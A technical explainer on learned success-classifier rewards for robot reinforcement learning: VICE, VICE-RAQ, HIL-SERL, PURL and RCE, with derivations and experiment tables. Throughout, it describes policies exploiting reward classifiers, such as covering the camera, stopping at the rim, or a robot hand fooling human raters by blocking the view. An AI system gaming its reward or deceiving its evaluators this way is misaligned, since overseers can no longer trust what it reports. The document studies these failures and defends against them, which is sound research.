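This form comes from Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a classifier called the *discriminator* learns to tell real images from those produced by a generator, which trains to make its images pass as real. The ideal discriminator is $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the density of the real data and $q$ that of the generator. If $q$ is already known, the network can learn $p$ alone. Finn, Christiano and colleagues showed that a GAN of this kind is mathematically equivalent to an existing algorithm for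 inverse reinforcement learning, with the policy as the generator and demonstrations as the real data.

Their version classified whole attempts. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this worked very poorly in practice and classified single state-action pairs instead. VICE uses their method but replaces the demonstrations with success examples.

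The reward in step 3 is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Since $D/(1-D) = p_\theta/\pi$, this equals

$$\log p_\theta(s, a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The second term is the entropy bonus from the objective above, so $\log p_\theta$ takes the place of the event's log-probability. VICE uses $p_\theta$ rather than $D$ itself because, at the end of training, the policy's behaviour matches the examples and $D$, unable to distinguish them, is one half everywhere. Any remaining information about the task is in $p_\theta$.

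VICE learns the probability of success only approximately, because the formula for $D$ accounts for how often the policy takes an action in a state but not for how often it visits that state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this biases their negatives.

We can work out what the classifier learns instead. Write $p_+(s)$ for the density of the success examples, as before, and $q(s)$ for the density of the policy's own states. Suppose also that the actions in the success examples look like the policy's. Then the best $D$ is the familiar $p_+/(p_+ + q)$, and the reward is

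$$\log \frac{p_+(s)}{q(s)}.$$

This is high where success examples are common and the policy's visits are rare. Its average over the states the policy visits is minus the KL divergence from $q$ to $p_+$. The policy therefore does best by visiting states in the same proportions as the success examples. This is imitation, which differs from making success as probable as possible.

### What happens to a false positive

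In the mug example, when the negatives come from random motion, as in the earlier table, the reward is $\log(0.9/0.01) = 4.5$ for a mug squarely on the coaster and $\log(0.1/0.01) = 2.3$ for one at the rim. Once the policy stalls at the rim and the classifier trains on its new states, the reward falls to 2.2 for a mug squarely on the coaster and −1.8 for one at the rim, so the policy no longer gains reward by stopping there.

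A view of the gripper covering the camera is an easier case, because no success example looks like it. The fixed classifier might give it a high score because neither class contained such an image. VICE adds the image to the negatives when the policy first reaches it, and because no similar positives balance it, further training can push its score towards zero. The policy then has little reason to choose this failure, 10 steps from the start, over the success 40 steps away.

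With a frozen reward, someone has to foresee the states that it wrongly scores as successes. Singh and colleagues write that avoiding exploitation would take negative examples covering the whole state space. VICE needs them only in states the policy visits. But it corrects a false positive only after the policy has found it, so the robot may spend time practising the wrong behaviour for each one.

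A correction may not last, either. Once the policy changes, its new attempts no longer contain the old failure, so nothing in the latest batch keeps that failure's score down. Fu, Luo and Levine describe how the reward in their own method can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy. To reduce this problem, they included the policy's samples from the previous 20 iterations among the negatives.

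Labelling every state of the policy as a failure also mislabels its real successes, which matters more as the policy improves.

### Maze, Ant and Pusher

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with the fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point has to move through a small maze, using an overhead image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 success states as examples. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to crawl to a goal 3 metres away, using its joint angles and coordinates, with 500 examples. In Pusher, an arm with seven joints has to push a cylinder to a goal, using camera images and joint measurements, with 10,000 examples.

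The fixed classifier learned to separate the same success states from an equal number of states that a random policy had visited. A third set of runs used a true reward of 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five trials, with the spread in brackets.

| Task | Query | VICE | Fixed classifier | True binary reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
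| Maze | ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze | ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant | ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE ended closer to the goal than the fixed classifier in every row. The difference is clearest on Ant and Pusher, where the fixed classifier failed to solve the task. In the Maze rows, the spread is about as large as the difference between the two methods. Switching between ALL and ANY changed VICE's results very little.

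The Ant results also look like exploitation. The robot starts 3 metres from its goal, but with the fixed classifier under the ANY query it ended 3.93 metres away on average. We would expect this if training led the robot to places that the classifier wrongly scored as successes. But final distances alone can't establish that. A classifier that gave the same low score everywhere would also leave the robot wandering, and these figures don't include the learned reward that the failed policies earned.

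The comparison also changes both the source and the number of negatives, so it doesn't separate their effects. VICE takes negatives from the states the policy visits, and it uses far more of them, since each update on Ant brings a batch of 10,000 while the balanced fixed classifier had 500 in total. I would guess that the source matters more, because a random policy seldom reaches the states that a trained one does, however long it runs.

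VICE beat the true reward on Ant and Pusher. The true reward is accurate but almost always zero, so the robot learns nothing until it happens to enter the goal region. VICE's reward can rise before the robot reaches the goal, an effect known as *reward shaping*. On Ant, results with the true reward varied widely between trials. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as the hand-written formula based on distances. On Maze, the true reward did better, with a final distance of 0.11, compared with 0.20 or 0.23 for VICE. This is probably because random movement finds the goal easily enough in a small maze, so shaping adds little and errors in the learned reward still hurt performance.

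### What VICE costs

VICE depends entirely on the success examples it has at the start, and it needs many. Singh and colleagues put the usual number for image tasks at around 50,000, well above the 10,000 used for Pusher. With only a few, the classifier can memorise those particular images by their lighting or background, and could then score a new, real success as a failure.

Because $\pi(a \mid s)$ appears in the formula for $D$, the original method also needs an action with each success example, but a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't include an action.

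Some later methods get their positives from other sources. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) uses the same kind of adversarial reward, but takes the robot's own successful attempts as positives and its failed attempts as negatives. This requires a separate signal of which attempts succeeded, the kind of signal that success examples were meant to replace.

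Another obstacle is how much practice VICE needs. It trains its policy with an *on-policy* algorithm, which learns from attempts by the current policy and can't keep reusing old ones. On Ant and Pusher, Fu and colleagues used batches of 10,000 steps for 1,000 iterations, or 10 million steps. A robot would need around 100 days without a break to take that many steps at the pace of the real mug task, about 6,200 steps in 90 minutes. Singh and colleagues later made an off-policy version that reuses old experience.

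The reward for a given state also changes during training. In the rim example, a mug squarely on the coaster earned 4.5 at first and 2.2 later. If the policy came to visit that state as often as it appears among the examples, the reward would be 0. These changes make the policy's earlier estimates of future reward out of date. The final reward may not be useful for training a new policy, either. Fu, Luo and Levine report that rewards from the end of adversarial training are difficult to optimise from scratch, because they overfit the last policy's behaviour. Someone with a second robot would probably have to repeat the whole process.

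Simpler classifiers are still used. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots assembly tasks such as inserting a peg or a memory module, uses a separate success classifier for each task and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's score exceeds 0.85.

### When the classifier separates too well

In the mug example, the success examples contain no image with the mug away from the coaster, so $p_+$ is zero for all such images. A perfect classifier would therefore output $D = 0$ whether the mug was one centimetre from the coaster or thirty, and a policy that had never reached the coaster would get no indication of which way to push.

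The shaping effect must therefore come from the classifier's imperfection. A neural network tends to give similar outputs to similar images, so a mug near the coaster may score slightly higher than one far away. Training tends to reduce this difference, because it labels both images as failures.

GANs have the same problem. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, start from the fact that natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A generator's images usually do too, and two such surfaces almost never line up. They prove that a perfect discriminator then exists and that its gradient is zero almost everywhere on both surfaces, even if the surfaces are extremely close. If a trained discriminator is within $\varepsilon$ of the perfect one, the gradient that reaches the generator under the original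 GAN loss is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 1% of $M$. As the discriminator improves, the generator has less and less to learn from.

To test how quickly this happens, they trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. This happened even after 25 passes, when the generated images looked remarkably good.

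The theorem doesn't carry over directly to VICE, since the policy learns by comparing the rewards of different actions, not by differentiating through the classifier. VICE's logarithmic reward may also preserve differences that $D$ hides. For example, scores of one in a million and one in a billion correspond to rewards of about −14 and −21. But both scores are already almost perfect for a failure, so classifier training does little to ensure that the state nearer the goal gets the higher score. The policy might therefore follow a difference in reward that is unrelated to progress toward the goal.

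In Li and colleagues' maze example, an ordinary success classifier gave almost no reward along the way to the goal, which they link to Arjovsky and Bottou's result. They report that such poor shaping also occurred in their experiments. Stopping the classifier's training early or penalising large weights can make the boundary between success and failure less sharp, but in their maze doing so created misleading peaks in the reward. They instead estimate the classifier's uncertainty about each state.

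Singh and colleagues trained the classifier with *mixup*, which blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. A mix of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. They found that this made the learned reward smoother and easier for the policy to learn from.

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) instead limits how much information about the input the discriminator can use. An encoder turns each input into a noisy code, and training adjusts a penalty to keep the information in the code below a chosen limit. Telling two classes apart perfectly takes one bit, so a limit below one bit makes perfect separation impossible. In a test with two bell-shaped distributions, tightening the limit turned a sharp boundary into a gradual slope. The method also taught simulated humanoids from recorded motion substantially better than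 earlier adversarial methods did. Those experiments used demonstrations of whole movements, so they don't show how well the method would work with isolated success examples.

Smoothing makes a classifier easier to exploit. A classifier that scores a mug higher as the mug nears the coaster also rewards a policy for leaving it just short. Under VICE, a policy that stopped there would fill the negative examples with near misses, and training on them would make the classifier's boundary sharp again.

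## VICE-RAQ: asking a person about the states the classifier scores highest

The most direct protection against a faulty classifier is to have a person label every state, since a person can usually see whether a mug is on a coaster. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give a very accurate reward, but a robot passes through tens of thousands of states while learning one task. Their method, *reinforcement learning with active queries* (RAQ), has a person label a few dozen of them. VICE-RAQ adds these queries to VICE, whose only other information about the task is the initial set of success examples.

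### Which state to ask about

*Active learning* means letting the learning algorithm choose which data a person should label. The usual rule picks the input the classifier is least certain about. If the classifier gives a state the success probability $p$, its uncertainty in bits is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues instead ask about the state with the highest $p$ among those the robot has visited since the last question. Here are five invented states from the mug task.

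| Camera image | Score $p$ | Entropy | Success? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper covers the camera | 0.97 | 0.19 | No |
| Mug squarely on the coaster | 0.93 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Mug at the rim | 0.52 | 1.00 | No |
| Mug 5 cm from the coaster | 0.30 | 0.88 | No |
| Mug at the edge of the table | 0.02 | 0.14 | No |

The usual rule would select the mug at the rim for the person to label. The answer would improve the classifier's accuracy near its boundary, but the policy would keep covering the camera, because that earns the most reward. The entropy rule ranks the covered camera fourth of the five, since the classifier is confident about it. The highest-score rule selects it first. Once the person says no and the classifier has trained on the answer, the next question will probably be about the mug on the coaster.

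Singh and colleagues ask about the highest-scoring states mainly because the classifier needs to avoid false positives rather than be right everywhere, and only a state with a high score can be a false positive. Training also pushes the policy towards high scores, so the top-scoring state is likely to be where the policy is heading. They add that failures are much easier to come by than successes, so asking about a probable failure is a poor use of the person's time. They also tried the entropy rule, but it didn't work very well.

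The rule misses real successes that the classifier scores low. If the classifier gives 0.02 to a book in a slot that none of the photographs show, the robot never asks about it. By the earlier argument about false negatives, this does little harm as long as some other success is still rewarded.

The robot asks at fixed intervals, which Singh and colleagues chose based on the expected length of training and the number of questions they were willing to answer.

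### What the answers change

Plain RAQ adds each state the person labels to the training set as a success or a failure, and trains the classifier further on the enlarged set. The classifier does not train on the robot's other observations. In the physical experiments below, the questions covered between 0.2% and 0.4% of the time steps.

VICE-RAQ uses every visited state as a negative example, as VICE does. A "no" from the person therefore adds nothing, and VICE-RAQ discards it. A "yes" adds a new success example. Plain RAQ has reason to ask about the highest-scoring states because they may be false positives, but in VICE-RAQ the repeated training on visited states removes false positives. Asking about the highest-scoring state instead serves to find successes, since that state is the one most likely to be a success. The new examples also come from the robot's own attempts, so they show the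 arm and the lighting as they are during training, which photographs of a hand-arranged scene may not.

The state that got a "yes" also stays among the negatives, but this hardly matters for that one image. Suppose that each training batch has equal numbers of positives and negatives. If the image is one of 81 positives and one of 6,200 negatives, the formula for $D$ gives it

$$\frac{1/81}{1/81 + 1/6200} \approx 0.99.$$

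Similar successes that nobody has labelled are a bigger problem, because they count only as failures.

### Making VICE run on a robot

The original VICE needed millions of steps. Singh and colleagues replaced its on-policy algorithm with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and trains on it repeatedly. The buffer holds states and actions but no rewards. Each time the algorithm draws a step from the buffer, it computes the reward with the current classifier, so the policy never trains on an outdated classifier's scores.

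The classifier's negatives come from the same buffer. Strictly, old states should get weights that correct for the difference between past policies and the current one, but Singh and colleagues omit them, as earlier work on adversarial imitation had done. As a side effect, old false positives stay among the negatives after the policy has changed, which should reduce the forgetting that Fu, Luo and Levine described.

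Using the buffer, however, makes the classifier slower to react to new false positives. Suppose that a tenth of the success examples are at the rim of the coaster, and that after 5,000 steps elsewhere the policy reaches the rim and spends 100 steps there. A batch from the current policy alone would contain only rim images, and the ideal score there would fall to $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$. In the buffer, rim images make up only 2% of the states, so the ideal score is still about 0.84.

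VICE also needed an action for every success example. Singh and colleagues instead sample one from the current policy for the state shown in each photograph. They argue that training still ends at the same point, because by then the policy's actions match those an expert would have supplied.

The last change is mixup, the blending of images and labels described earlier, which encourages the score to change linearly between a failure image and a success image. The algorithm draws $\lambda$, the share of the first image in each blend, from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. The simulated experiments use $\alpha = 1$, which makes every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Larger values of $\alpha$ concentrate $\lambda$ near one half.

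It isn't obvious that mixup should help, because a blend of two photographs shows two faint mugs, while the robot sees one solid mug somewhere in between. In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but made pushing slightly worse.

### Simulated and physical tests

The simulated tests used only 10 success images per task, with five training runs for each method. In the pushing task, VICE-RAQ and the off-policy version of VICE succeeded in every run, while RAQ, the fixed classifier and a true binary reward succeeded in only some. In the door task, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success in all five runs, VICE and RAQ each succeeded in only some runs, and the fixed classifier and the true reward failed in all but one. The results for picking up the ball were similar.

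Singh and colleagues ran the physical tests on a Sawyer arm with seven joints. The policy saw only the camera image. They provided 80 success examples for each of three tasks: pushing the mug onto the coaster, draping a cloth smoothly over a box, and putting a book into any free slot on a shelf. They tested each trained policy in 10 trials. The question counts in the table apply only to VICE-RAQ and RAQ.

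| Task | Questions | Training | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing | 25 | 6,200 steps, 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 50 | 25,000 steps, 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 75 | 19,000 steps, 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Ten trials are enough to distinguish a 100% success rate from 0%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, and ten failures with one as high as 31%. Ten trials aren't quite enough to distinguish 100% from 60%, because two equally good policies would show a gap that large in about 9% of such comparisons.

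The bigger weakness is that repeated trials test a finished policy and don't measure how the same method would do if trained again. Each percentage appears to come from a single training run, and in simulation both VICE and RAQ varied a lot from run to run. VICE solved simulated pushing five times out of five with 10 examples, yet it scored 0% on the real arm with 80. The 25 questions added at most 25 images to those 80, a small change to explain a jump from 0% to 100%. Those images may have been exactly the ones the classifier lacked, or VICE may have had an unlucky run.

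The table doesn't show whether RAQ or VICE is better, since each wins one task and they tie on the third. The evidence that VICE-RAQ beats the fixed classifier is much stronger, because it does so in all three physical tasks and in the simulated runs. The evidence that VICE-RAQ beats RAQ or VICE alone comes mainly from the door and ball tasks.

For the draping task, Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward based on the distance from the gripper to a goal position. The gripper moved to the goal in a straight line and did not drape the cloth over the box.

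### When the person is wrong

Labels from a person protect against exploitation only where the person can recognise failure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from 2017 in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

VICE-RAQ's query rule makes such mistakes more likely because it picks the images that look most like success. Standing next to the robot wouldn't always help, because in the pushing task the chosen image could be up to 250 steps old (more than three and a half minutes at that experiment's pace), and the mug may have moved since. The person then has to judge from the photograph, and can't tell from it whether a mug at the rim is a success. A mistaken "yes" stays among the success examples for the rest of training.

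Singh and colleagues list the questions as a limitation, since answering about 50 per task is still a burden on a person. They suggest that choosing questions by the classifier's uncertainty might work better, and that sharing data between tasks might reduce the number needed.

### Collecting the mistakes before training

Later systems from the same university, Berkeley, mostly moved the labelling to before training. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a software package for training physical robots that includes three reward options: a hand-written reward, a classifier trained on labelled successes and failures, and VICE. In their experiments, they used the gripper's position as the reward for inserting a component into a circuit board. They list a binary classifier, the package's alternative to VICE, for routing a cable and moving an object between bins. The policies succeeded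 in all 100 trials of each task.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor called HIL-SERL, which uses a frozen classifier for nearly every task. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control and presses a button when it is complete. This typically gives 200 success images and 1,000 failures in about five minutes. For some tasks, the person then collects extra images of the kind the classifier gets wrong, both false positives and false negatives. False positives are easier to foresee when most plausible ones are near misses, such as a memory module only partly in its slot.

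The classifiers were between 95% and 99% accurate on evaluation data, depending on the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues don't divide the errors into false positives and false negatives in these figures. If the evaluation data have the same mix of one success to five failures, a classifier that always outputs "failure" is 83% accurate. With that mix, a classifier with 95% accuracy could accept up to 6% of failures or miss up to 30% of successes, depending on how its errors were divided. If it accepted 6% of failures, and those errors fell at random, almost every failed attempt of 100 steps would include at least one false success.

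Yet the trained policies had a 100% success rate on every task. After the robot had assembled parts of a computer, the computer started, which was a check that didn't depend on any classifier. These results are consistent with the argument that a policy will find the errors of a fixed classifier, because these policies did not explore freely. They started from 20 to 30 demonstrations, which supplied half of every training batch, and a person watched the robot and took over when it went wrong. That probably kept the arm away from most of the strange states in which a classifier fails. The results support using a frozen classifier with demonstrations and supervision, but provide little evidence about using one alone.

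One task, training a robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, used no classifier. A person labelled the result of every attempt. Training took 10,000 steps at 20 steps per attempt, which comes to about 500 labels, compared with 25 to 75 for VICE-RAQ.

The HIL-SERL recipe is still in use. For *PAKT*, published in September 2026, Johannsmeier and Narang collected about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task before freezing the classifier. They deliberately included images of parts that were half inserted, seated at an angle or touching the wrong slot, which they say made the reward considerably more reliable.

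*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checks for robot policies, reports that the only evidence that reward models resist exploitation comes from each model's own developers. The survey proposes scoring the policy at regular points during training with a panel of other checkers not used in its reward. A policy that has only learned to score well on its own classifier would then fail the panel's checks.

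### Hand-written checks and updated classifiers

Some recent systems avoid a trained success classifier. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It counts a grasp as successful when the gripper is closed and a detector has found the object for five steps in a row. *BEE* (2026), a method for similar policies, gives a reward of 1 for completing tasks such as hanging up a snack packet. For aligning a cloth, its reward is the change in how well the cloth lines up with a target area in the image. Moving the cloth away and back therefore earns nothing in total before discounting, which closes the loophole in the vacuum-cleaner example. General reward models can score many tasks without a new classifier for each, but in tests for *Robometer* (2026), one of them often gave the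 top score to a robot handling the wrong object.

Requiring several positive results in a row removes many random errors. If 3% of failures pass at random, only about 1 in 1,000 pass twice in a row. But this doesn't remove an error that persists, such as one caused by a gripper that stays in front of the camera. In a test in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a success detector decided when a robot should move on to its next instruction. Random errors at a rate of 10% did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false positives damaged performance drastically and false negatives only moderately. But the paper points out that a real detector's errors would tend to repeat from one moment to the next, so a single missed success could delay the robot for a long time.

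Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, returned to updating the classifier during training. Their robots receive a reward when a person confirms success or when the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive frames. Only the person's confirmations become positive examples. Every other frame becomes a provisional negative, even if the classifier has just rewarded it, so training doesn't reinforce the classifier's false positives. A new version of the classifier goes into use only if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two labels, exceeds 92% on held-out frames, and it then replaces the old one gradually. Unlike VICE-RAQ, the system never recomputes stored rewards.

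In one test, a robot arm learned to push a piece of candy while the scene changed twice during training. The original classifier's balanced accuracy against the person's labels fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The updated classifier's accuracy dropped after each change but recovered, ending at about 96%. This is strong evidence that a classifier can fail if it is not updated when the scene changes, though it comes from a single run. The 96% is less informative because the comparison frames came from the same collection that the updated classifier trained on.

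Zhang and colleagues also caution that these figures measure agreement with the person's confirmations, not true success. If the classifier correctly labels a frame a success before the person presses the button, the frame still counts as a negative, and the classifier is then trained to score it lower.

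## PURL and RCE: when the policy's own successes are labelled as failures

VICE and VICE-RAQ count every state the policy visits as a failure. Early in training this is nearly true. Suppose that later on a share $\sigma$ of the policy's states are successes that look just like the success examples, and the rest are clear failures. At a success state $q(s)$ is then $\sigma\,p_+(s)$, so the best classifier gives

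$$D(s) = \frac{p_+(s)}{p_+(s) + \sigma\,p_+(s)} = \frac{1}{1+\sigma}.$$

$D$ is 0.99 when 1% of the policy's states are successes, 0.67 at 50% and 0.5 at 100%. The reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ falls from 4.6 to 0.69 and then to zero. So as the robot gets better at the task, it receives less reward for the same outcome, a mug on the coaster.

This mislabelling might do little harm by itself, because a perfect classifier still scores clear failures at 0 and the policy still earns more reward by succeeding. But it also encourages a neural network to memorise its examples, which is already a risk when there are few of them. Once the policy's images and the success examples are alike, a classifier that uses only the position of the mug can't get its average loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while one that recognises the eighty original photographs by their lighting can get close to zero.

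Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, observed this in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which is related to VICE but uses full demonstrations. They kept some demonstrations out of the training set and tracked how the classifier scored them. As the policy improved, the classifier still labelled the training demonstrations as successes but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones.

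### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

The policy's states are really a mixture of successes and failures, and nobody has recorded which are which. Learning from known positives plus a mixture of this kind goes by the name of *positive-unlabelled (PU) learning*. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture and $p_-(s)$ the density of failures, so that

$$p(s) = \eta\,p_+(s) + (1-\eta)\,p_-(s).$$

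If we had labelled failures, we would minimise

$$\eta\,E_+[-\log D] + (1-\eta)\,E_-[-\log(1-D)],$$

where $E_+$ averages over successes and $E_-$ over failures. We can't compute the second term directly, but the mixture equation gives it by subtraction. We take the loss from calling every unlabelled state a failure and remove the part that comes from the successes hidden among them:

$$(1-\eta)\,E_-[-\log(1-D)] = E_u[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,E_+[-\log(1-D)].$$

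Here $E_u$ averages over the policy's states, and the success examples stand in for the hidden successes.

Minimising the corrected loss separately at each state, as for the ordinary classifier, gives $D(s) = \eta\,p_+(s)/p(s)$. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the state is a success. If all the policy's states were successes, $\eta$ and $D$ would both be 1, whereas the ordinary classifier would give 0.5.

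A neural network can break the subtraction. The left side is an average of losses, so it can't be negative. On the right, though, the subtracted part grows without limit as the network's output for memorised success examples approaches 1. With $\eta = 0.5$ and outputs of 0.99 on the examples and 0.3 on the policy's images, the right side is $0.36 - 0.5 \times 4.6$, or about −1.9. Xu and Denil therefore use a *non-negative* form of the loss from earlier work on PU learning:

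$$\eta\,E_+[-\log D] + \max\big(-\beta,\; E_u[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,E_+[-\log(1-D)]\big).$$

The constant $\beta \ge 0$ allows for noise in small batches. When the difference falls below $-\beta$, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorising.

The idea is also used outside robotics. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes the same non-negative loss for reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) treats one trusted answer as the positive example and a small language model's own answers as unlabelled.

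### PURL in simulation

Xu and Denil call their method PURL. They tested it on walking with a two-legged figure, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red block on a blue one. The classifier saw only images, while the policy had the simulator's own measurements. The positives came from 50 demonstrations per task, or 200 for stacking. (They aren't quite success examples, since every state in a demonstration counts as positive, including those before the task is complete.)

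On walking, all the methods came close to the expert. On lifting, the plain GAIL classifier overfitted from the start and the policy never learned the task. Randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the images fixed that, but the non-negative PU version learned faster and ended near the expert's level. On stacking, the PU version did much better than the other methods, though it didn't reach the best possible performance. Its classifier continued to accept all the held-out demonstrations.

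They also changed the shape of the other objects on the table between the demonstrations and the policy's training, so a classifier could separate the two sources perfectly while ignoring the object to be lifted. The PU versions still beat the versions with ordinary negatives, which is good evidence that the correction works against irrelevant clues.

PU learning can protect a frozen reward too. Xu and Denil trained a reward model on images with known rewards, taken from policies at every stage of learning, and then trained new policies on its output. The walking figure learned to hold a walking pose without moving. The arm dropped the banana and kept earning a high reward because the gripper had left the camera's view. In stacking, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. This is more direct evidence of exploitation than the final distances in the VICE experiments, because Xu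 and Denil show both the behaviour and the reward it earned.

PURL adds a second classifier that estimates whether the reward model is reliable in a given state. It is trained with the reward model's training images as positives and the policy's states as unlabelled data. The reward is set to zero wherever this classifier outputs 0.5 or less. On the lifting task, policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. When the second classifier treated the policy's states as negatives, the reward was much too low.

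The weak point is $\eta$, whose true value is unknown. On lifting, the classifier scored everything as failure when the assumed share was low and as success when it was high. With demonstrations, Xu and Denil found values of 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking by search. The search presumably compared finished policies on a true reward, which isn't available to a robot that has only success examples.

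Xu and Denil also held $\eta$ fixed, although they note that it should rise as the policy improves. A value of 0.5 implies that half of an untrained policy's states are already successes. This is more plausible when the examples are demonstrations, because the early part of a demonstration looks much like the behaviour of an untrained robot. It would be badly wrong for photographs of a finished task, yet the non-negative loss would still push a large share of the policy's states towards high scores, including some false positives. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which states score highly depends on the network's biases.

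### RCE: learning the chance of future success directly

In VICE and PURL, a classifier supplies the reward, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then fits a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. Eysenbach and colleagues' method, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE), trains a classifier to estimate future success directly, so it needs no separate reward model.

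We can again read discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ at each step that the attempt stops. Let $F(s,a)$ be the probability that the task is complete when it stops, given that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Either the attempt stops now or it continues to the next state $s'$ and action $a'$:

$$F(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success} \mid s) + \gamma\,E[F(s',a')].$$

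Now take a classifier $C(s,a)$ whose positives are state-action pairs that lead to success and whose negatives are pairs drawn from all the robot's experience. If we weight the positives by the overall chance of future success, their weighted density is $F(s,a)\,p(s,a)$, against $p(s,a)$ for the negatives. The best classifier is therefore

$$C = \frac{F}{1+F}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{C}{1-C} = F.$$

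Training would maximise $E[F \log C + \log(1-C)]$ over the robot's experience, but $F$ is the unknown. So Eysenbach and colleagues substitute the recursion for it. The part about success now becomes an average over the success examples, by Bayes' rule and the assumption that the person and the robot visit each state equally often. For the part about success later, they use the classifier's own output one step ahead, $w = C(s',a')/(1-C(s',a'))$. The objective becomes

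$$(1-\gamma)\,E_+[\log C(s,a)] + E\big[\gamma w \log C(s,a) + \log(1-C(s,a))\big].$$

As in VICE-RAQ, the actions in the first term come from the current policy.

Strictly, the first term should also be multiplied by $p(\text{success})$. Omitting this factor scales every estimate of $F$ by the same constant, so the same action still has the highest estimate. RCE therefore doesn't need a value for this probability, whereas PURL requires a guess at it.

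In the second average, $\log C$ has weight $\gamma w$ and $\log(1-C)$ has weight 1. That is the same as a cross-entropy loss with total weight $1+\gamma w$ and the target

$$y = \frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}.$$

A state from the robot's experience gets the label 0 only if the classifier predicts no chance of success from the next step. Otherwise, its label is between 0 and 1.

### One update with numbers

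Let $\gamma = 0.99$, and suppose a push moves the mug to a place where the classifier outputs 0.2 for the next action. Then $w = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and $\gamma w = 0.2475$, so the target for the push is $0.2475/1.2475 \approx 0.198$.

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.10 for the push. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw output (before the sigmoid maps it to between 0 and 1) is the weight times the error, $1.2475 \times (0.10 - 0.198) \approx -0.12$. A gradient step of size 1 raises the score to about 0.11. If the next state's score doesn't change, further updates bring the push's score to 0.198, where $C/(1-C)$ is 0.99 times its value one step later.

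Credit spreads backwards like this from the success examples, so a push that starts 30 centimetres from the coaster can receive credit even if nothing in the photographs resembles it. An ordinary success classifier that separates successes from other states too well doesn't provide this guidance. In practice, RCE averages the one-step target with one computed from ten steps ahead. This substantially improved results on pushing and on opening a drawer.

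Whether RCE cures the problem of mislabelled successes is less clear. Consider a finished state in which the mug stays where it is, so that the next state is the same one. The updates balance when

$$w = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{p_+(s)}{p(s)} + \gamma w,$$

which gives $w = p_+(s)/p(s)$ and $C = p_+(s)/(p_+(s)+p(s))$. This is the formula we started with, except that $p$ covers the robot's whole stored experience. The score of a finished task still falls as the robot finishes it more often. But a state $k$ steps earlier has $\gamma^k$ times the value of $w$, so the values along the way fall in proportion and keep their order.

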